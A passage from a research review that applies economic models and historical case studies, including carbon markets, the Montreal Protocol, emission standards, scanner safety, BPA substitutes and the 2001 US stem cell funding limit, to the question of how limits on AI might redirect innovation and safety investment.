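Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance that the technology is disastrous and an average wait of 20 years for the disaster if it is. Half of the industries using the technology could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times their output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6% or 3.8%. Their formula gives these adoption paths:

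| Years | Chance that the technology is disastrous | Industries using it, 2.6% growth | Industries using it, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

Adoption starts slowly and accelerates once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe. Surprisingly, a more promising technology spreads more slowly, because its damage grows with its capabilities and, when most of its benefits lie far in the future, a delay sacrifices relatively little. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

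The result is sensitive to how heavily people discount the future. Acemoglu and Lensman use a rate of 4% a year. At 6%, with everything else unchanged, the faster-growing technology would reach every industry after about 24 years instead of almost 60. The slower-growing one would take about 31 years, so the faster-growing technology would now spread first. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, so it can't be applied to the most dramatic forecasts of growth from AI.

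Without regulation, firms switch to a new technology too early because they ignore the damage to others. A tax set separately for each industry could correct this, but a uniform tax cannot change the order in which industries switch. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which might be profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy. They therefore propose barring the technology from the most dangerous industries until a set date and letting the others use it freely. They prove that some policy of this kind always improves on no regulation. A regulator designing one must know which uses are most dangerous, but not whether the technology as a whole is safe.

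All of this assumes that people learn about the danger simply by waiting. Joshua Gans's *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) shows that if they learn by using AI, faster adoption is generally better because harms come to light sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can stop using the technology afterwards. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Tyler Cowen made a similar point about an earlier version of Acemoglu and Lensman's paper and added that its model leaves out rival nations.

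The answer probably differs between harms. People may find out only through wide use whether chatbots damage schoolchildren's learning, but researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model helps to design a pathogen before anyone releases it. Gans accepts that being able to learn in the laboratory is a reason for caution and for research aimed at finding harms. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting and learning by use in one model, with a cap that changes as information arrives.

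### How a weak rule can lower safety

A regulator also has to decide whom to regulate. A general developer typically builds a model, and a specialist then adapts it for a use such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model the two firms' choices as a game. The developer first brings the product to some level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the firms share the revenue. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so sharing the work costs less than leaving it to one firm.

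In the simplest case, revenue equals the level of safety, and the firms split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 to safety, for a total of 0.50. The developer adds its 0.25 because the specialist would add only 0.25 whatever the developer did, and a less safe product would earn less.

If the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can add nothing and leave all the safety work to the specialist. The developer's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245, the specialist's falls from 0.19 to about 0.005, and safety drops from 0.50 to 0.49. When the firms split revenue equally, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to the required level, so a weaker requirement of 0.38 would reduce it by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this type where both firms get part of the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist lowers safety.

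A requirement above 0.50 on the specialist alone raises safety, although the developer still leaves the specialist as much of the work as the specialist can bear. Regulating both firms works better. If the developer must reach 0.50 and the specialist must bring the product to 1.0, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. Both firms would have liked to invest more from the start, but each gets only half of the revenue from its own effort and, without a binding rule, can't trust the other to keep a promise to invest more.

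The backfiring effect occurs only if the developer would have invested in safety voluntarily. If customers pay nothing for protection against a particular danger, such as a model's help with a cyberattack on strangers, a weak rule may have no voluntary effort to displace. For the same reason, the finding that both firms profit from regulation does not extend to such dangers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) also models a provider and the firms that use its model, and finds that audits and fines increase safety investment, though they might slow adoption. A fixed standard is easier to exploit, possibly because the developer knows exactly how much work the specialist must do.

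### When dearer computing power makes AI safer

Some limits work by making an input scarce and expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines how a higher price for computing power affects safety. Competing developers divide their computing between performance, which helps them win the race, and safety, which reduces the chance of disaster. A higher price makes them buy less computing for both, so the chance of disaster could rise or fall.

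Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical developers, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only if

θ > α / β

In the model, α is the percentage by which safety improves when computing devoted to safety increases by 1%, and β is the equivalent for performance. θ is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1%. More expensive computing therefore helps if powerful systems are much harder to make safe than weak ones.

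Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a price rise makes developers halve all their computing. If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster improve by about 19%, because the systems are weaker and easier to control. If θ is 0.5, the odds worsen by about 16%, because the lost safety research matters more. Jensen and colleagues checked the condition by solving the model for many combinations of values, but did not prove it.

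In the same analysis, subsidizing one developer's computing makes a disaster very unlikely if the subsidy is large enough to make its rivals uncompetitive, because that developer no longer has to hurry. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely. US export controls on chips raise costs for some developers and not others, so the condition for identical developers is not enough to determine whether the controls make AI safer.

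### What the models imply for bans

None of these models supports a general rule for or against bans. Gans ranks a research ban last when the harm is moderate and people can stop using a technology that proves harmful. When people cannot stop, Acemoglu and Lensman support temporary bans on particular uses. An earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), finds a role for a hard limit even in research. In their model, a regulator that does not know how firms learn can charge a fixed fee for risky research and set a quota on experiments. Firms pay nothing extra to continue up to the quota, so they remain free to stop if the results are bad.

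The models are more consistent about when a ban is attractive. The case for one is stronger when the harm would be very large, or when nobody could undo it or pay for it. When people can discover the harm only by using the technology, and can then stop it, the case is stronger for allowing use and making users pay for the damage.

Only Gans's two-path model lets scientists choose between competing designs. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so a ban on use cannot slow or redirect research. Laufer et al. and Jensen et al. treat safety as something firms buy more or less of, and a limit in their models cannot lead to the invention of a safer kind of AI.

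These answers also depend on numbers that theory cannot provide. Researchers could use experiments to estimate some of them, such as how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. The chance that an untried design will prove disastrous is much harder to estimate, because there is no record of how similar designs turned out.

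## Statistical studies of environmental, chemical and product-safety rules

Limits on AI are too recent for economists to have measured much of their effect, but governments have restricted pollution and hazardous chemicals for more than half a century. Patent offices record what each invention does, who owns it and when the owner applied for the patent, so economists can count inventions in a restricted technology and in its alternatives. Much of the research on these restrictions examines higher prices, which push inventors in the same direction as a limit without forbidding anything. The closest parallel to a binding limit on AI is the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer.

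### Energy prices and the direction of invention

David Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used US patents from 1970 to 1994 to test whether higher energy prices lead to more energy-saving invention, as Hicks predicted. He measured each technology's share of all patents, so that a general rise in patenting would not be mistaken for a response to energy prices. Popp's later summary of the work, *Lessons From Patents* (2003), reports that solar energy patent applications rose from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975 as inventors reacted to the first oil crisis. Across 11 technologies, a lasting 10% rise in energy prices increased patenting by about 3.5%, and more than half of the effect came within five years.

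Patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes the decline to diminishing returns, because successive energy patents were less useful to later inventors. Under a permanent limit on AI development, research on alternatives might likewise surge and then decline.

Popp had no comparison group, so anything else that changed with energy prices could have distorted his estimate. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) reduced this problem by comparing car companies. Fuel taxes differ between countries and companies sell in different places, so a Japanese tax rise affects Toyota more than General Motors. Using patents from 80 countries, the study found that firms facing higher fuel prices patented more on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars and less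 on combustion engines. The response was larger than Popp's. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Eugenie Dugoua, 2023) reports the study's estimates as 8% to 10% more clean patents when fuel prices are 10% higher.

Aghion and colleagues also found the path dependence that the theory of directed technical change predicts. Companies that had worked mostly on combustion engines tended to continue with them, and companies whose inventors lived near other inventors of clean technology did more work on clean technology.

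Higher fuel prices have a less certain effect on research into more efficient combustion engines. They make each litre saved worth more, but they also shrink the market for cars that use these engines. Patents in the energy industry suggest that as fossil fuel prices rise, inventors at first work both on renewable energy and on burning fossil fuels more efficiently, and turn away from fossil fuels only when prices rise further. A mild limit on an AI method might therefore lead mainly to improvements in that method.

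### The European carbon market

The EU's Emissions Trading System, launched in 2005, caps the total emissions of more than 12,000 power stations and industrial plants. Operators must hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit and can trade permits. To save on administration, the EU included only large plants. A company with one large plant therefore came under the cap, while a company of the same size with several small plants did not.

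Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, used this accident to match regulated companies with unregulated ones that were similar, including in their patenting histories. Over its first five years, the market increased low-carbon patenting by 36.2% among 3,428 matched companies, or by 9.1% across all of the roughly 5,500 regulated companies. These companies' other patenting also rose very slightly, so other research did not decline.

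However, regulated companies own only a small share of low-carbon patents, so the carbon market raised the European total by less than 1%. Calel and Dechezleprêtre also examined 12,000 likely suppliers and buyers of low-carbon technology and found no convincing evidence that they had responded to the market. Low-carbon patenting surged across Europe after 2005, but the carbon market accounted for only 2% of the surge.

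The cap was also easy to meet. Permits cost about €10 on average and often much less, and power companies achieved most of the early reductions by running gas plants ahead of coal plants. Calel and Dechezleprêtre roughly calculate from Popp's results that a €10 carbon price should eventually raise energy-saving patenting by less than 2%. The small overall effect is therefore unsurprising for such a weak limit, and a strict one might have a larger effect.

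### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foams, solvents and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. The US banned CFC sprays by 1978. Manufacturers needed little research to comply, because they could switch to pumps and roll-on deodorants.

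Some chemical companies began looking for substitutes for the uses where CFCs were harder to replace, but they gave up around 1981 because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of further regulation. Scientists' warnings and the possibility of a future rule were not enough to sustain the research.

In 1987 high-income countries agreed in Montreal to halve their production and use of CFCs by 1998. The treaty restricted CFC trade with countries that did not join and threatened to ban imports of goods made with CFCs, so manufacturers had little to gain by moving to those countries. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out. Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade.

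Dugoua examined whether the treaty caused the research that made this possible. She listed 14 molecules that experts considered the best substitutes and searched for their names in US patents and scientific articles. Her comparison group was 28 industrial chemicals that pollute the air but don't affect ozone. The two groups followed parallel trends before 1987. Afterwards, each substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than expected from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400%. The number of scientific articles mentioning the substitutes rose by more than 500%.

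Many patents mention several of the substitutes, so this method counts them more than once. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 molecules as a single group and compared it with a mix of other chemicals weighted to resemble it before the treaty. This gave smaller but still large increases of about 135% for patents and 177% for articles, which are probably the safer estimates.

#### How ready the substitutes were

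Substitutes for CFCs were only partly ready before the treaty, although its success is often attributed to industry already having them. Chemists had known of candidate molecules since the 1930s and knew that a good substitute would resemble a CFC but contain less chlorine. One candidate, HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production, though its toxicity limited its uses. Companies still had to test most of the others for toxicity, find an affordable way to make them and redesign equipment to use them.

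Dugoua's monthly figures show that patenting grew gradually after the treaty. If companies had already finished this work in secret, they should have rushed to patent it as soon as the treaty made it valuable. Also, 87% of the firms that patented substitutes after 1987 had never done so before. DuPont and Allied, the two most active companies, probably had a head start, since they filed some influential patents within weeks. Consumer pressure is unlikely to explain the increase, because patents also rose sharply for substitutes used only in industrial processes that consumers never see.

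The treaty thus turned known candidates into usable products, so it is weaker evidence that a limit can lead researchers to discover an alternative nobody has thought of. The companies with the most CFC patents also tended to have the most patents on substitutes, perhaps because the new chemicals were closely related to the old ones. AI developers might adapt as easily to a safer design that used their existing skills, but a fundamentally different design would be harder to adapt to.

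Dugoua argues that starting with a modest target helped. The 50% cut was about as much as industry thought feasible, but it was binding, so companies invested in meeting it. Their research lowered the expected cost of going further, which made a complete phase-out easier to negotiate.

#### The substitutes' own harms

The replacement gases also caused problems. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) still destroy some ozone, so governments later added them to the phase-out. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do almost no damage to the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a, the usual replacement in fridges and car air conditioners, warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Scientists had estimated this effect by about 1990, while companies were still introducing the gas. Governments did not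 agree to cut HFCs worldwide until 2016, in the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol.

The main CFCs destroy ozone and warm the climate even more per tonne than their replacements, so the switch reduced both harms and was not harmful substitution in the full sense. But demand for cooling kept growing, and a treaty written to protect ozone gave companies no reason to choose the substitute that was best for the climate. Some newer refrigerants warm the climate very little but break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water and whose toxicity European regulators are now assessing.

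### Technology-forcing standards

Legislators sometimes set a standard that no existing product can meet and give industry a deadline to invent one that can. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut emissions of three pollutants from new cars by about 90% within five or six years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could extend the deadlines by one year if the technology was not available.

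The carmakers asked for a one-year extension in 1972, and the EPA refused. A federal court told the EPA to reconsider, and in 1973 the EPA granted the extension but set interim standards, with stricter ones in California. Congress postponed the full standards again in 1974, during the energy crisis. In 1975 the EPA granted another year because it feared that catalytic converters, which most manufacturers were using to clean the exhaust, might emit harmful amounts of sulphuric acid. In 1977 Congress set new dates and relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides.

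| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) | Original model year | Model year in which the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994, after a limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

Despite these delays, the law changed the technology quickly. Most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year, and by 1981 manufacturers were widely using a more advanced type that treats all three pollutants together. The interim standards kept pressure on manufacturers while the final ones were delayed. Because lead ruins the converters, the law also hastened the removal of lead from petrol, which was a major health benefit.

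The episode shows how hard it is for a regulator to know what is feasible when the companies it regulates have most of the expertise. American carmakers said they could not meet the 1975 limits in time, but Honda weakened their case by demonstrating an engine that met the limits without a catalytic converter. An AI regulator may also need a competitor or an independent laboratory to test developers' claims that a safety requirement is impossible to meet.

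The short deadline may also have influenced the kind of solution carmakers chose. A carmaker with five years to comply had good reason to add a device to its existing engine rather than develop a new kind of car. The same would probably be true of an AI developer with a year to meet a safety standard.

Standards can also stop encouraging improvement once companies meet them. Before 1990, US rules required most new coal power plants to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Popp found that inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur, because a plant gained nothing by exceeding 90%. Congress then switched to tradable permits, which rewarded every additional tonne removed. Scrubber patents fell, but each year's new knowledge raised removal efficiency by 1.71%. In 1995, utilities installed 11 units that removed at least 95%.

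*What Do We Know About Environmental Innovation* (2019), a review by the US think tank ITIF, cites evidence that market-based policies consistently lead to more innovation and that other policies do not. It also considers clear performance standards important. Scrubbers complicate the usual ranking of policies, because the mandatory standard produced more patents than the market did, although the market's patents were more useful. If regulators tied an AI cap to a safety milestone, developers could respond as the scrubber inventors did before 1990, by looking for the cheapest way to pass.

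### Safer scanners after publicised overdoses

In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans, which combine X-rays from many angles into detailed images. The New York Times then published more than 20 articles about the risks of medical radiation.

In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2019), Galasso and Luo compared patents on radiation safety with patents on other features of the same kinds of device. Safety patents rose to about 3.4 a year in each technical category, about 110% more than the 1.6 the researchers would have expected. Companies may have moved staff from other features to safety, which would exaggerate the difference. With more distant comparison groups, such as medical implants, the increase was 36% to 87%.

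Some of the new technology was simple, such as a warning when the dose exceeded a threshold. Manufacturers also revived iterative reconstruction, a way of computing images that can reduce the dose by up to 90%. Engineers had known of it since the 1970s but had shelved it because it took about 45 minutes to produce one image slice, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. Faster computers had since made it practical, though at first it was still slower and radiologists found its images harder to interpret. A safer technique can thus remain unused for decades until customers care enough about safety to accept its drawbacks.

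No new law forced these changes. Congress considered a bill to require certification of scanner operators but never passed it, and investigators found that the manufacturers had broken no rules. Hospitals wanted safer machines, partly to avoid being sued. The case therefore provides evidence about demand for safety but little about binding limits. Patients and hospitals were also paying to protect themselves, whereas a customer who buys access to an AI model may not bear the harm the model does to others.

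The top five manufacturers responded most strongly, increasing their safety patents by about 280%, compared with 110% for smaller companies. They also appear to have gained market share. A similar demand for safety in AI could strengthen the companies already at the frontier.

Evidence on legal liability, which Gans's model favoured over a ban, is mixed. Galasso and Luo found in earlier work that US states which reduced doctors' liability for malpractice had less patenting of medical devices, so liability seems to have encouraged innovation there. But when makers of the plastics used in implants faced a sudden increase in liability, they restricted their supplies, and innovation in implants fell sharply. Implants were a small market for these suppliers, so it was easier for them to leave than to improve safety. A cloud provider or data supplier that became liable for AI harms might do the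 same.

### Bisphenol A and its relatives

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used in hard clear plastics, food-can linings and the coating on till receipts. It can act like the hormone oestrogen. Canada, the EU and the US had banned it in baby bottles by 2012, and the EU has restricted it in receipt paper since 2020.

Many baby bottle manufacturers switched to polypropylene, a plastic that contains no bisphenols. Receipt paper needs a chemical that reacts with a dye when heated, and many paper makers chose bisphenol S, whose structure is very similar to BPA's. In 2015 Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed laboratory and animal studies and concluded that bisphenols S and F were about as hormonally active as BPA. In 2023 the EU added bisphenol S to its list of substances of very high concern because of its effects on hormones and reproduction.

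Manufacturers prefer to replace a banned chemical with a similar one because it works in the same equipment and products. But a molecule that behaves like BPA in a factory is also more likely to behave like BPA in the body, so the easiest substitute may be the most likely to cause the same harm. In AI, a substitute that gives developers the same capabilities as a restricted method, with little retraining of staff or rebuilding of software, could likewise share that method's dangers.

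Regulators can reduce this problem by restricting a whole class of chemicals or by checking substitutes before companies adopt them. In late 2024 the EU adopted a ban on BPA in materials that touch food, and the regulation also covers other hazardous bisphenols. When the US phased out CFCs, companies had to ask the EPA to approve each substitute for each use, and Dugoua counted 1,001 such requests. For AI, a comparable rule would require developers to show that the replacement for a forbidden training method is safer before using it at scale.

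### Whether industry moves to places with weaker rules

A pollution haven is a place that attracts polluting industry through weak rules. Some of the best evidence on pollution havens comes from within the US, where the Clean Air Act imposes stricter rules on counties with dirty air. Calel and Dechezleprêtre cite research showing that environmental rules discourage companies from opening new plants but increase investment in existing ones. In 2002 Michael Greenstone estimated that, relative to other counties, heavily regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries between 1972 and 1987. Some of these jobs probably moved to less regulated counties, so the national loss would have been smaller.

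A tighter rule has also moved work across a border to a place where it did more damage. In 2009 the US tightened its standard for lead in the air, and recyclers sent more used car batteries to Mexico, where the rules were weaker. The economists Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that more babies were then born underweight near Mexican recycling plants.

There is also strong evidence that most industry stays where it is. Emissions of the main air pollutants from US manufacturing fell by about 60% between 1990 and 2008, while output grew. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker attributed most of the fall to factories making the same products more cleanly, and only a small part to a shift towards cleaner goods. Multinational companies do not appear to have moved emissions out of Europe because of the carbon market, but permits were so cheap that they had little reason to.

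Relocation is therefore most likely when the restricted work is easy to move and compliance is expensive. A cement works is expensive to move and cement is heavy to ship, while used batteries are easy to transport by lorry. Some parts of AI development are hard to move and others are easy. Large data centres take years to build and need a lot of electricity, but researchers can emigrate, and a company can rent computing power abroad or copy a finished model in minutes. A limit on large training runs would probably be harder to evade by moving than a limit on research ideas.

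### Patents as a measure and the difficulty of measuring harm in AI

Most patents have little commercial value, and a patent does not prove that anyone uses the invention. Companies also keep some discoveries secret, more often in some industries than in others. Chemical companies have a strong reason to patent because competitors can analyse a product and copy it. An AI developer can hide a training method inside its own data centres. A count of AI patents or published papers could therefore fall because developers had become more secretive, even if they were doing as much research.

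Patents are also a poor measure of safety, so researchers have to test separately whether a substitute is safer. In Dugoua's data, a patent on an HFC counts as a successful response to the treaty, regardless of the gas's effect on the climate. A similar study of BPA could count a patent on bisphenol S as a move towards safer materials.

That test is often possible for carbon and chemicals. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate whichever factory emits it, and inspectors can measure the sulphur leaving a chimney. By the end of 1988, scientists had assessed how 12 of the candidate substitutes for CFCs would behave in the atmosphere. The treaty could therefore name the forbidden molecules and tighten its limits as the alternatives improved. But its drafters measured the harm that worried them and neglected another.

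AI danger has no standard unit of measurement comparable to a tonne of carbon. It depends on what a model can do, whether it behaves as intended and who has access to it. Pretraining loss is easier to measure, but it tracks capability, so a cap on it is more like a limit on a car's horsepower than a limit on its exhaust.

The effects of an AI limit would also be harder to study statistically. There are too few frontier developers to repeat Calel and Dechezleprêtre's comparison of thousands of companies. The effect on patents that Dugoua measured took two years to become statistically significant, and the one Popp measured took about five years to reach half its full size. If a comparable study of an AI limit took that long, developers might have replaced the methods it examined before it produced a result.

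## A natural experiment: the 2001 US limit on embryonic stem cell funding

Rules on pollution and product safety restrict what companies emit or sell, so they affect research only indirectly. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted research itself by limiting which human embryonic stem cells scientists could study with federal money. Other countries had different rules, and the policy did not apply to neighbouring fields of biology. Economists therefore treat it as a natural experiment, meaning an event that happens to affect one group while leaving similar groups unaffected. The limit was based on a moral objection, not a safety concern.

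### What federal money could pay for

Scientists take embryonic stem cells from inside an embryo about a week old. This destroys the embryo, but the cells can then multiply indefinitely in a laboratory. Their descendants form a stem cell line that many laboratories can share. Because the cells can become any type of cell in the body, doctors hope to use them to replace tissue lost to diseases such as Parkinson's.

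James Thomson and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin isolated the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998. They used private money because the Dickey Amendment, a clause in the federal budget since 1996, barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Government lawyers concluded in 1999 that federal money could still pay for research on cells that others had extracted privately. The Clinton administration planned to fund such work but left office before awarding any grants.

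Bush allowed federal funding only for embryonic stem cell lines that already existed. According to *Update on Existing Human Embryonic Stem Cells*, from the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, removal of the cells from the embryo had to have begun before 9 p.m. on the day he announced the policy. The embryos had to be left over from fertility treatment, and the donors had to have consented without payment. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) ruled out federal money for work on later lines, for creating embryos for research and for cloning embryos. The President's Council on Bioethics' *Monitoring Stem Cell Research* (2004) explains that the policy had a cut-off date because grants for work on later lines would have rewarded people for destroying more embryos.

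Federal law still allowed all of this research if companies, donors or states paid for it. A scientist who worked on both eligible and ineligible lines had to run two separate laboratories.

The White House expected more than 60 lines to be eligible. NIH later counted 78, but many existed only as frozen stocks. Researchers could obtain one in the summer of 2002 and 12 by the autumn of 2003.

The policy also provided the first federal money spent on human embryonic stem cells, about $10.7 million in 2002. This was an increase from 2000, and the policy was a limit only compared with what scientists had expected from the Clinton plan. Any estimate of its effect therefore depends on that counterfactual.

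In March 2009 President Barack Obama opened federal funding to research on newer lines. The Congressional Research Service (2009) notes that the Dickey Amendment still prevented the government from paying to create them.

### How far American research fell behind

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted the later papers that cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells, assuming that anyone building on the early work would cite it. They sorted the citing papers by the country of the corresponding author. For comparison, they did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off individual genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, few laboratories could switch between them, and the funding limit did not affect RNA interference.

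The researchers then used a difference-in-differences method. They measured how American output on embryonic stem cells changed relative to the rest of the world, and compared this with the corresponding change in RNA interference to account for any general decline in American science relative to other countries. They repeated the comparison using articles printed next to the 16 papers in the same journals, and using papers on other stem cells, which come from adults or animals.

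| Period | Compared with RNA interference | Compared with neighbouring articles | Compared with other stem cell work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% below | 37% below | 28% below (not statistically significant) |
| 2002–2003 | 59% below | 46% below | 36% below |
| 2004–2007 | 29% below | 23% below | 5% above (not statistically significant) |

Furman and colleagues summarize the shortfall as 35% to 40%, mostly from 2001 to 2003. If American scientists would otherwise have written 100 follow-on papers in 2002 and 2003, the main estimate implies they wrote 41. By 2007 the gap was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

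The policy can hardly have caused the drop in 2001, because Bush announced it in August and a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues suggest that the cause was uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put grant applications on hold. If so, the prospect of a limit can slow research before anyone imposes one. However, the yearly figures are noisy. By the same measure, American output was already more than a third below the expected level in 1999, although that estimate was only weakly significant.

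### Why a later study found no overall effect

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. They divided other countries into those with permissive rules and those with strict rules, and compared each group's share of these papers with its share of papers in two other fields.

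| Location of authors | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Permissive countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Strict countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The US share of embryonic stem cell papers was as high as its share of RNA interference papers and higher than its share of other stem cell papers, which was 31% if earlier decades are included. Vakili and colleagues concluded that the policy did not significantly affect the total amount of American research.

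The two studies disagree less than this suggests, because Vakili and colleagues also saw a lag in the early 2000s. Scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after Thomson's discovery, about 2% of the total, so even a severe shortfall in those years would barely change the American share for the whole period. Furman and colleagues estimated the early years separately. They also had more papers to work with, because they counted every paper that cited the early research, including those that did not use the cells.

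The studies also use different baselines for US performance. Vakili and colleagues compared the US share in this field with its share in other fields. But the US had pioneered this field, so its share might have been higher than in other fields without the policy, and a 34% share could still reflect a loss.

In *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012) doubt that RNA interference is a good comparison, because it requires neither rare materials nor specially trained staff, whereas embryonic stem cells are difficult to obtain and keep alive. They counted only papers whose authors had experimented with the cells and found that the American share was steady, at 41.2% in 2002–2006 and 41.6% in 2007–2011. But both periods came after the policy began, so these figures can't rule out an initial drop.

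Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell*, found that the American share of embryonic stem cell papers rose from 22% in 1998–2001 to 31% in 2006–2008, while the American share of RNA interference papers fell from 47% to 34%. The 22% figure is based on only 14 American papers.

The policy probably delayed American research by a few years without permanently reducing it. The length of the delay is uncertain because the estimated effect is largest in the years with the fewest papers.

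### How American scientists recovered

Rich universities recovered fastest. Furman and colleagues found that output after the policy was about 33% below the expected level at the 25 leading US research universities and 46% below at other American institutions. The leading universities had almost fully recovered by 2004, while the others were still somewhat behind in 2007. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. It kept its embryonic stem cell work physically separate from federally funded research. Private funding for the whole field roughly equaled federal funding.

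American scientists also worked with foreign partners. Papers with both American and foreign authors fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards, while papers by Americans alone fell further behind. Vakili and colleagues found that Americans working on embryonic stem cells worked with scientists in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with those in strict ones, compared with 1.5 times in the two comparison fields. Many of these partners were in Canada, Britain and Israel.

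State governments were slower to respond. In 2004 California's voters passed Proposition 71, which authorised $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research, and several other states set up smaller programmes. New Jersey paid out the first state grants in December 2005. American output had begun to recover in 2004, so state money can't have started the recovery, but it may have sustained it. States provided $250 million for embryonic stem cell research in 2007. From about that year, publications rose steeply in the states that had begun funding early and fell in those that never did. California came to produce 30% of American papers and Massachusetts 12%. Both were already strong in biology, which may be one reason they chose to fund the work.

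Research moved to other funders, states and countries, and scientists changed jobs too. *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization* (Huang and Jong, 2014) cites earlier studies in which researchers moved to states and countries with better funding.

A condition on public grants would probably have even less effect on frontier AI, since companies pay for most of it. It would mainly affect university researchers, especially those without wealthy donors. If these researchers do much of the independent safety work, a funding limit could slow that work more than it slows the developers.

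### The creation of new cell lines

The policy was meant to discourage the creation of new lines, so its effect should be clearest in papers on that work. Moon and Cho separated these from papers on turning the cells into other cell types and on medical uses. The American share of papers on new lines fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005, then recovered to 27% in 2006–2008. In 2002–2005, the American share of the other two kinds of paper rose to about 32%.

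These percentages come from 2, 5 and 30 American papers, so the initial fall means little. A better comparison is with the US share of all embryonic stem cell papers in 2002–2005. At that share, the US would have published about 11 papers on new lines instead of 5. Moon and Cho calculate a 2% probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance.

Over the whole period, 70% of American papers on new lines had foreign co-authors, compared with 37% of American papers on turning stem cells into other cell types. American researchers may have relied on partners abroad for work that federal money could not support. But the two American papers on new lines from 1998–2001 also had foreign co-authors, so this practice may have begun before the policy.

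The Dickey Amendment already barred federal funding for creating embryonic stem cell lines before 2001. Bush's policy reduced demand for new lines, because no scientist could use a federal grant to study them.

### Companies developing cell therapies

Huang and Jong examined whether the policy also affected companies developing treatments made from living cells. In 2002, American companies moved 26 new cell therapies into testing and foreign companies moved 5. By 2005 the numbers were 10 and 24, although American companies regained the lead in 2006. Huang and Jong argue that weak public funding deprives companies of new ideas and makes investors and partners less confident.

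American projects begun in 2001–2003 also failed more often than foreign ones (92% compared with 85%), whereas before 2001 they had failed slightly less often. But only 52 American projects began in those three years, and at the foreign rate about 44 of them would have failed instead of 48. A difference of four projects is weak evidence, even though it was statistically significant in one version of the analysis.

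The share of the industry's cell therapy deals that involved American universities also fell, from 15.8% in 1998–2000 to 10.3% in 2001–2003. The number of these deals rose from about 10 to 11, but the total number of deals grew faster.

The largest weakness is that the data cover all cell therapies, not only embryonic ones. More than a third of the American projects used patients' own cells, which the policy did not restrict. Huang and Jong interpret the wider decline as a spillover from the funding limit, but something else affecting American biotechnology companies could also have caused it. *How public money for science leads to new medicines* (Benda, 2019) quotes Jong as accepting that it is hard to generalize from a single case.

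### Why most scientists used the same few lines

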